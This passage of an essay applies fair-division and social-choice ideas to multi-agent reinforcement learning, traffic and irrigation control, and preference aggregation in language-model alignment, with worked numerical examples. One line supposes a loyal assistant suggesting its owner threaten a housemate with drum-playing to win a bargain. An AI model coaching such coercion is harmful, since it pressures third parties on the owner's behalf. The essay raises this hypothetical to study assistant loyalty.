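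One solution is to treat only the most basic requirements as needs. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, considers a rule that first gives everyone enough to live on and then divides the rest equally. Under this rule, Ben could claim extra money for food but not for wine. The rule avoids many arguments about tastes, but people still have to agree on how much is enough.

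### What else we need to know

So the objection is right that everyone can be satisfied with an unfair arrangement. It doesn't follow that "fair" only means "fair by my utility function". Even if Ana and Ben want very different societies, they can still find out how she got the house, whether he could have earned the money to buy it, and whether a larger deal would benefit them both. They can also find out whether Chloe has ever had an alternative to P, and whether somebody who asks for more is ill or merely hard to please. They may disagree about how much each fact should count, but that dispute is more specific than one about whose utility function to use.

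Suppose two households both live under P, with utilities of 10, 2 and 2, and nobody in either could do better by leaving. In one, the three residents drew lots for the best position and will draw again every year. In the other, Ana owns the building and has persuaded every other landlord in town to turn Ben and Chloe away. A rule that uses only this year's utilities must treat the two households alike, and all six residents would say they had no better move.

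## Who sets the objective when a system serves many agents?

Engineers who build a traffic controller or a team of robots have to define "best", because the program has to raise or lower some number and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. People with access to the code of a designed system can therefore look up whose utility function it serves.

### Rewards and utility functions

Many such systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. With several agents, the designer can give them all the same reward or give each its own. A reward may also have several components, such as travel time and cost, which a utility function turns into one number. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019),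 the designer can use one utility function for the whole team, let each agent have its own, or combine the agents' utilities with a social welfare function.

| | One utility function for the team | One for each agent | A social welfare function over the agents' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for all | A football team | Friends choosing a holiday | An outsider choosing the friends' holiday fairly |
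| Separate rewards | Left out as unrealistic | Commuters who pay their own fares | An auction that should be fair to the bidders |

The friends all get the same holiday, with the same price, hours of sunshine and number of museums nearby, but they can still disagree about where to go because they care about different things. People with the same utility function can also have conflicting interests. Two commuters may weigh time and money identically and still both want the only taxi, which is why one cell of the table is empty.

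In the survey's commuting example, a taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while a train costs 5 and takes 30. Two people who both take the taxi split the fare. Suppose the prices are in euros, and a minute is worth 50 cents to Ana and 10 cents to Ben. Their total costs, counting time, are these:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taxi | 15 | 11 |
| Taxi alone | 25 | 21 |
| Train | 20 | 8 |

If a separate program minimises each person's cost, Ben's program chooses the train whatever Ana's chooses, so Ana's chooses the train too, and the total cost is 28. A designer who minimises the total puts them both in the taxi, which lowers it to 26 but costs Ben 3 more than the train. If Ana pays him €4 to share, each of them is €1 better off than on the train. But Ben could take the money and still catch the train. Rădulescu and colleagues note that a negotiated plan can be better for everyone than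 a stable one if the agents have to keep to it.

The designer also has to decide whether to apply the utility function to each result or to the average. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes every day. Another takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 80 on the tenth, an average of 26. If Ana must never spend more than 40 minutes travelling, judging by the average would wrongly favour the second route. The same decision determines whether two people who take turns being late count as equally treated.

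### Making local learning serve a global score

Suppose two cleaning robots share a flat, and the designer wants the highest total cleanliness score. One robot in the kitchen adds 10 to the score, and two robots there add 14 between them. One robot in the hall adds 6. The best plan is one robot in each room, which scores 16.

If the robots in a room split its score equally, two robots in the kitchen get 7 each. Either would get only 6 by moving to the hall, so both stay, and the total is 14.

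A *difference reward* solves this problem. It gives each robot the global score minus what the score would have been without that robot:

*D*ᵢ = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ.

With both robots in the kitchen, each gets 14 − 10 = 4. If one moves to the hall, it gets 16 − 10 = 6, so it learns to move. This works because *G*₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what robot *i* does, so any change in that robot's behaviour changes its reward and the global score by the same amount.

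Giving both robots the full global score would also have this property. But with a hundred robots, each one's reward would rise and fall mostly because of what the other ninety-nine did, and it would be hard to learn anything from it. Subtracting *G*₋ᵢ removes much of this noise. The price is that somebody has to estimate what would have happened without each robot. (The payments that make honest reporting pay have the same structure, since each person ends up with the group's total value minus what it would have been without them.)

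Difference rewards don't guarantee the best result. Suppose the robots score 10 if they lift a table together, 6 if both sweep, and 3 if one sweeps while the other tries to lift the table alone. If both are sweeping, neither can raise the score by switching alone, so they may never learn to lift the table together.

The formula also works for any global score, whoever chose it. Suppose the scores above reflect how much Ana cares about the kitchen. Ben spends his evenings in the hall, so he would score the hall at 12 with one robot and 17 with two, and the kitchen at 4 with one. If the designer uses Ben's scores, each robot gets 17 − 12 = 5 for staying in the hall with the other and (12 + 4) − 12 = 4 for moving to the kitchen. Both robots therefore stay in the hall, cooperating as well as before but for Ben's purposes instead of Ana's.

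### Choosing a social cost function

Engineers often add up everybody's costs to avoid choosing one person's score. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) object that this assumes the costs are comparable, and mention unintended results such as very long waits for taxis in remote areas. They propose that the designer first decide which comparisons between people are justified, then choose a social cost function that needs no other comparisons, and finally use that function to select or evaluate outcomes, drawing only conclusions that the justified comparisons support. A designer who already wants a particular function can work backwards to find out what additional information it requires.

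For irrigation, they argue that nobody can reliably compare what water is worth to farmers with different crops and soils. They therefore recommend maximising a version of Nash's product in which each farmer's benefit is raised to the power of that farmer's water rights. Suppose three farmers with rights of 3, 2 and 1 share 600 units of water. If farmer *i* has rights *c*ᵢ, receives *x*ᵢ units and gets a benefit of *q*ᵢ from each, the product is highest when the sum of *c*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ) is highest. A little more water raises a farmer's term by *c*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ per unit. These amounts must be equal at the maximum, because otherwise moving water between farmers would raise the sum. The farmers therefore get 300, 200 and 100 units.

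The benefit per unit, *q*ᵢ, no longer appears in the formula, so the designer doesn't need to know it and farmers can't gain by exaggerating it. Maximising total benefit would have given all 600 units to whichever farmer benefited most per unit. But the rights now determine the whole result, so if the first farmer's family acquired its rights by driving out the neighbours, the formula preserves that advantage.

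In their traffic example, 40 long-distance commuters drive through a junction on their way to work, and 40 short-distance commuters start at the junction. From there, everyone can take either of two roads. To illustrate with invented delays, suppose the long-distance commuters need 20 minutes to reach the junction, the slow road always takes 20 minutes, and the fast road takes a quarter of a minute for every car on it. Without any control, all 80 drivers take the fast road, which then also takes 20 minutes. Sending half of them along the slow road cuts the fast road's time to 10 minutes, but somebody has to decide which half.

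| Rule | Who takes the fast road | Long-distance delay | Short-distance delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Everyone | 40 | 20 |
| Lowest total delay | Any 40 drivers | 30 or 40 | 10 or 20 |
| Total delay, plus extra weight on the worst-off | All long-distance drivers | 30 | 20 |
| Product of the savings compared with no control | Each driver, half the time | 35 on average | 15 on average |

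All three forms of control reduce the total from 2,400 minutes to 2,000 and differ only in who benefits. When the worst-off get extra weight, short-distance drivers gain nothing from the new system, whereas using the product saves every driver an average of 5 minutes.

The choice between these rules depends on whether the designer is willing to compare different commuters' delays. One view is that delays are comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day. Another is that long-distance commuters accepted longer drives in exchange for larger houses, so comparing their delays with other commuters' would be misleading. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this decision can be political as well as technical. It has to be political in part because the designer can't determine from facts about traffic whether anyone owes the long-distance drivers compensation for their first 20 minutes.

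Their final step also limits what an engineer can claim about the result. Control reduces total delay by 17 per cent if we count the drive to the junction, and by 25 per cent, from 1,600 minutes to 1,200, if we don't. If the choice of zero point is arbitrary, so are these percentages. We can still say that one change saves twice as much as another, because moving the zero point doesn't affect the savings.

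### An assistant with one owner

A *principal* is a party on whose behalf a designed system acts. A personal assistant may have a single principal, its owner, but a traffic system does not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell contrasts an assistant that is loyal to its owner with one that weighs everybody's preferences. Of the four arrangements, a loyal assistant owned by Ana would negotiate for P. An impartial one that added up the three columns would work for Q, which Ana likes least, so she would have little reason to buy such an assistant.

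If Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a loyal assistant, they are back to bargaining, and whoever can afford the most capable assistant may get the best terms. Ana's assistant might suggest that she threaten to play the drums. An impartial assistant wouldn't take sides, but its designer has to choose how to compare the three people's gains.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a middle position, in which the ideal assistant mainly serves one person but respects other people's preferences and values. It might try to dissuade an angry owner from hurting someone, and might refuse a request to harm others directly. Such limits would presumably rule out the drums. It is less clear whether they would stop the assistant from arguing for P. If the three live under R, a move to P would leave Ben and Chloe each worse off by 3, which looks like harm. If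 they already live under P, the assistant only has to help Ana refuse to change. The limits therefore need a baseline for judging harm, and the choice of baseline can favour one side, as the choice of disagreement point does in bargaining.

### How pooled ratings combine disagreeing people

A language model with many users has to give answers that suit people with different values. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they tend to choose. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually pool the raters' comparisons, so each answer gets a single score rather than a separate score for each rater.

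According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, so the developers have used a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare every pair of four possible answers, P, Q, R and S. An answer gets 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, with ties split equally. R and S get 5.5 points each, Q gets 4 and P gets 3, so the reward model would rank R and S first, although Q has the highest total utility.

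*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) introduces a measure of how much this can matter. An alignment method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that a policy could have achieved, divided by the average utility it actually achieves. (A policy is a rule for choosing answers.)

Suppose 70 people get 1 unit of utility from a brief answer and nothing from a cautious one, while 30 people get 10 units from the cautious answer and nothing from the brief one. The average utility is 3 for the cautious answer and 0.7 for the brief one. If everyone always picks their favourite, the brief answer wins 70 per cent of the comparisons. If training then makes the model always give the brief answer, the distortion is 3 divided by 0.7, or about 4.3.

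In practice, people's choices vary, and the variation can reveal how much they care. In the usual model of pairwise choice, someone who values one answer 1 unit more than another picks it about 73 per cent of the time, while someone with a gap of 10 units almost always picks the one they prefer. The brief answer's share then falls to about 51 per cent. It still wins, but it would lose if 60 people preferred it instead of 70. For this reason, *Distortion of AI Alignment* can give less pessimistic bounds than older work that assumed people always choose their favourite. The method relies on everyone's choices varying in the same way. Otherwise, a careless person's preferences look weaker than they are, and a decisive person's look stronger.

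A single score per answer also can't represent a majority cycle, like the one over the roof, the garden and the kitchen. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use scores, *Nash learning from human feedback*. It sets up a game in which two policies each propose an answer and people vote between them, and it looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not to Nash's bargaining product.) In the building-fund example, that policy would choose each option a third of the time. But if 51 people prefer one answer and 49 prefer another, it would always choose the majority's answer, so the method handles cycles but doesn't protect minorities.

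Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, record which group made each comparison. In their example, half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Each answer wins half of every pooled comparison, so a reward model trained on the pooled data scores B, the compromise, no higher than A or C. If the developers learn each group's utilities separately and then maximise the product of the two groups' utilities, or the utility of the worse-off group, they get B.

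The rule selects B because it favours equality and compares single answers, not averages over many. Even with the groups recorded, a developer who added utilities would have no reason to prefer B, because each answer has the same total of 1. Comparing averages would not single out B either, because giving A half the time and C half the time would also be worth ½ to each group on average.

Learning each group's preferences separately leaves less data for each. Zhong and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that all the groups' rewards depend on a small set of shared features. They also choose policies using pessimistic estimates of each policy's value to the groups.

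They take the list of groups and their weights as given, but both can change which answer wins. For example, a fourth answer, D, might be worth 0.4 to the first group and 0.6 to the second. B, worth 0.5 to each group, wins with a product of 0.25 against 0.24 for D. If the second group registers as two groups with the same preferences, the products become 0.125 for B and 0.144 for D, so D wins.

### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

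Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better ways of aggregating preferences would not be enough. One of their objections is that ratings often don't measure what people want. Raters usually judge whether an answer is harmless or helpful, not whether it makes their own lives better. If most raters miss an insult, their ratings don't show that it is harmless, and it may be better to ask the people it targets. Even if most users would enjoy stories that copy an author's work, the author might have a reasonable claim to a veto. They therefore argue that we should treat ratings as evidence about a standard, not as the standard itself.

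They also object to the more ambitious idea of a single powerful AI system that works out everybody's preferences and maximises the total. People may have no definite preference between some options, let alone one that we can compare with other people's. The calculation would be enormous, as critics of central planning have long argued about whole economies. Companies that answer to investors and governments also have little incentive to build an impartial system.

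Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car, for example, would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would follow the norms for good assistants. They think people will agree on such standards more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people who can't agree can each use their own system.

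This is a strong case against one system that maximises everything, but it is weaker for systems whose job is to divide something among people. A traffic controller can't use "follow the rules of the road" to decide which 40 drivers should get the fast road. The drivers could negotiate a rule, but those who would do best without an agreement would have more bargaining power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms people *would* agree to if actual agreement is too difficult or incomplete. Somebody would still have to work out what those norms are, and Harsanyi and Rawls reached different answers.

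Their argument about ratings seems right even if one rejects the rest. A utilitarian who wants to maximise welfare also has reason to find out whether a rating measures welfare, politeness or legality before including it in a total.

### Whether a procedure escapes its author

A post on an online forum in August 2026 argues that every proposed answer to what society should maximise, from the salvation of souls to total happiness, has conspicuously served the preferences of whoever proposed it. The post recommends designing a procedure for finding out what people want, rather than specifying a goal.

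The claim blurs Rawls's distinction between interests *of* a self and interests *in* a self. Any goal that people sincerely propose reflects their own convictions, but it need not benefit them, as when a rich person argues for higher taxes on the rich. The historical pattern is still a good reason to be suspicious. We can check whether Ana has captured a system by applying the test for dictatorship, which asks what the system would have done if she had wanted something else.

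A procedure can do better on this test than a fixed goal, because its result can change when people's preferences do. But somebody has to choose the procedure. Even under the forum argument, designers need to score procedures against a social utility function, which they would use as a stand-in for how much people later regret the result.

Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, show how much one setting can determine. In their method for reaching a consensus, a facilitator chooses a number, ρ, between 0 and 1. The worst-off person's utility gets a weight of 1, the next person's gets ρ, the next ρ², and so on. At ρ = 1 the rule adds utilities equally, and near 0 it considers almost nothing but the worst-off. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the results are as follows:

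| ρ | Arrangement selected |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.71 | R |
| Between about 0.71 and 0.77 | S |
| Above about 0.77 | Q |

A facilitator who has seen everyone's utilities can therefore get any of three arrangements by adjusting ρ. But no setting selects P, so Ana couldn't get her favourite arrangement even if she were the facilitator. The procedure limits what she can take for herself, unlike letting her set any goal she liked.

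People can also gain power by influencing what others report. Adachi and colleagues prove that no rule of the kind they consider gives the same result under every pattern of social influence, unless everyone agrees on the best option. In one of their examples, an influential person's public votes reflect 90 per cent of their own utility and 10 per cent of a follower's, while the follower's votes reflect 60 per cent of the influential person's utility and 40 per cent of their own. If Ana influences Ben in this way, and we leave Chloe out, P has the highest total of publicly expressed utility, with 16 to R's 10, but Q would beat P by 13 to 12 on Ana and Ben's true utilities.

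The researchers correct for this by collecting a few private votes, which are harder to collect than public ones but free of influence, and using them to estimate how biased the public votes are. Their method treats all such influence as distortion. If Ben sincerely cares about what Ana wants, the facilitator has to decide whether to count his concern. Harsanyi faced the same choice and excluded preferences about other people.

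Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, argues that legal rules meant to redistribute authority among institutions typically require further decisions about their details. Similarly, an AI system needs someone to recruit the raters and word the questions, and that person can influence the result without changing the formula.

Under the forum argument, designers would try to keep such power small by settling as little as possible in advance. Its author reasons that the more varied people's wants may turn out to be, the riskier it is to rule anything out, so institutions should aim to increase people's capacity to pursue whatever goals they have. The author describes the step from variety to minimal rules as an unverified conjecture. Rules that settle little also favour whoever already does well, just as a veto favours Ana under P. One person's capacities can also conflict with another's, as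 Ben's trumpet practice does with Ana's sleep.

The three could vote on ρ instead of leaving it to a facilitator. If they already know the table, this amounts to voting on the arrangements, with Ana wanting a low value and Ben a high one. If they have to fix ρ for many unknown future decisions, they can't easily tell which value will favour them, so they have a reason to choose more impartially, at least until one of them notices that she is usually the worst-off.
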